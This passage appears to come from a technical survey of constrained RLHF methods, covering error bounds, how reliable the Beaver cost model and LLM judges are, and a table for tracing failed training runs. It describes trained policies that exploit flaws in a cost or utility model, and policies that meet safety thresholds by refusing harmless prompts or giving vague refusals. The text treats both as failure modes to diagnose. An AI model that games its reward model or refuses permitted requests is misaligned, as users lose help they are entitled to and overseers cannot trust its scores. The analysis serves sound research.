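where L bounds the curvature of the dual function and R is the upper limit on the multiplier. More computation shrinks the second term, but only more preference data or better features shrink the first. Errors in the reward model do less harm when they are small, because they lower the objective by at most ε₁²/(2β).

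In the cautious version, the engineer raises the threshold by ε₂ before solving for the multiplier. The resulting policy meets the true threshold whenever the error bounds hold. The higher threshold can lower the objective by up to 2Rε₂, in addition to the loss from reward errors and a small numerical error. With m constraints, the bounds must hold for m + 1 scores at the same time, but this adds only a logarithmic term to the amount of data needed. The guarantee for the search procedure doesn't cover several constraints.

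The bounds on the score errors are too loose for practical use. The main bound includes a factor of about e^(2B), where B is the maximum length of the score model's parameter vector. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the longest fitted parameter vector had a length of about 116, which makes that factor about 10¹⁰⁰. The calculation then gives only the trivial result that no error exceeds 2B.

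In that experiment, the policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt. It maximised safety subject to a helpfulness threshold, set at 70% of the available improvement in helpfulness. The shortfall from this threshold fell from 0.239 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the 74,000 training examples, and it was zero on the 7,000 test examples. These figures are all based on the learned scores, and Latham and Moharrami say that they do not measure the group's true welfare.

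Their guarantee also treats the set of prompts as fixed, so it complements a held-out test. If someone had a useful bound on the error in each response's score, the safest estimate of the true gain would be the measured gain minus both the sampling allowance and twice that bound, since the error can affect both the trained model's average score and the reference policy's.

### How reliable the published results are

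Most of the evidence that constrained training meets its thresholds comes from a narrow set of experiments. Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues (in their single-margin test) all started from the Alpaca-7B reproduction and used the Beaver reward and cost models for both training and grading. Zhang and colleagues' two-margin test used other score models, but it also trained and graded with the same ones. A policy that exploited a flaw in the cost model would therefore have passed these tests too. The tests also don't show how the methods perform on much larger models.

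Pandit and colleagues, who were testing a rival model of their own, found that the Beaver cost model reacts to sensitive words regardless of context. It labeled as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, and a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. It labeled only 11 of 100 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe. The rival model labeled 76 of them as safe, and an expert agreed on 73. The Beaver model also labeled 29 responses from another model as safe, but the expert judged 3 of those unsafe. As noted earlier, Dai and colleagues measured much higher accuracy for the Beaver model, so it is unclear how often it labels safe responses as unsafe.

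A margin removes score errors that depend only on the prompt, so it does not remove errors that occur when a cost model reacts to particular words in the response. Training against such a cost model may teach a policy to avoid those words instead of the harm, and to give vague refusals that never mention the danger.

The Beaver scores were better calibrated than the scores implied by Huang and colleagues' DPO models, but they may still be poorly calibrated. An engineer can check by grouping pairs of responses with similar predicted win rates and counting how often people preferred the predicted winner. If responses with a 2-point lead win 75% of comparisons instead of the predicted 88%, a 2-point margin represents a smaller improvement than it seems to. This check should include the trained model's responses.

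A language model judge can provide a second opinion, but its instructions often mix several properties, so a win does not show which property improved. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to judge safety, but also to favour responses that follow the user's request and to look for extra helpful information once a response is safe. In one of the HC-RLHF comparisons, the judge gave a single score for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, with priority for harmlessness.

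Different judges have also ranked models differently.

- In Peng and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, the Beaver cost model rated the Safe RLHF model safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 put SACPO ahead.
- In the RAD experiments, Chittepu and colleagues found that the version weighted around the 90th percentile looked less safe than Safe RLHF to their cost model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it won more comparisons against Safe RLHF than it lost.
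- After three rounds of Safe RLHF, people saw a larger gain in helpfulness than in harmlessness, while GPT-4 saw the reverse.

The two judges saw mostly different prompts in Peng and colleagues' experiment and entirely different ones in the RAD experiments, so those reversals are only suggestive. The RAD version's safety rate also varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs. To separate disagreement between judges from differences between prompts, researchers would need to have the cost model, the language model and people judge the same responses, one property at a time.

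### Tracing a failure

A failed test does not identify the cause, but the behaviour of the multipliers and a few extra measurements usually narrow it down.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks and remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier keeps growing | No policy can meet all the margins together; the reference policy almost never gives a good enough response; a cost has the wrong sign | Compute the dual function from reference responses. If it falls without limit, lower the margins or find a better reference policy. If it levels off while the multipliers grow, relax the margins slightly. If it has a minimum at finite multipliers, look for a fault in training. |
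| A multiplier stays at zero | Maximising the reward already meets the threshold; the sign or baseline is wrong; a logarithmic update started too close to zero | Measure the slack. If it is positive, the constraint needs no multiplier. If it is negative, check the sign and the baseline, then restart from the one-shot multiplier. |
| The model meets its thresholds by refusing | The utility model rewards any refusal; the network can't tell risky prompts from harmless ones; the margin is very strict | Count refusals on harmless prompts, including some that look dangerous. Set the harmlessness margin on risky prompts only, and add a helpfulness threshold on harmless ones. |
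| The model meets its thresholds only on training prompts | The model has overfitted; the engineer chose the checkpoint on the same prompts; the test prompts have a different mix of topics | Compare the slack by topic. Train on more varied prompts, update the multipliers on prompts outside the training set, and aim for a larger margin. Then test on new prompts. |
| The scores meet the thresholds but people see no improvement | Training has exploited errors in a utility model | Collect human comparisons of the trained model's responses and refit the utility model. Until then, raise β or choose an earlier checkpoint. |
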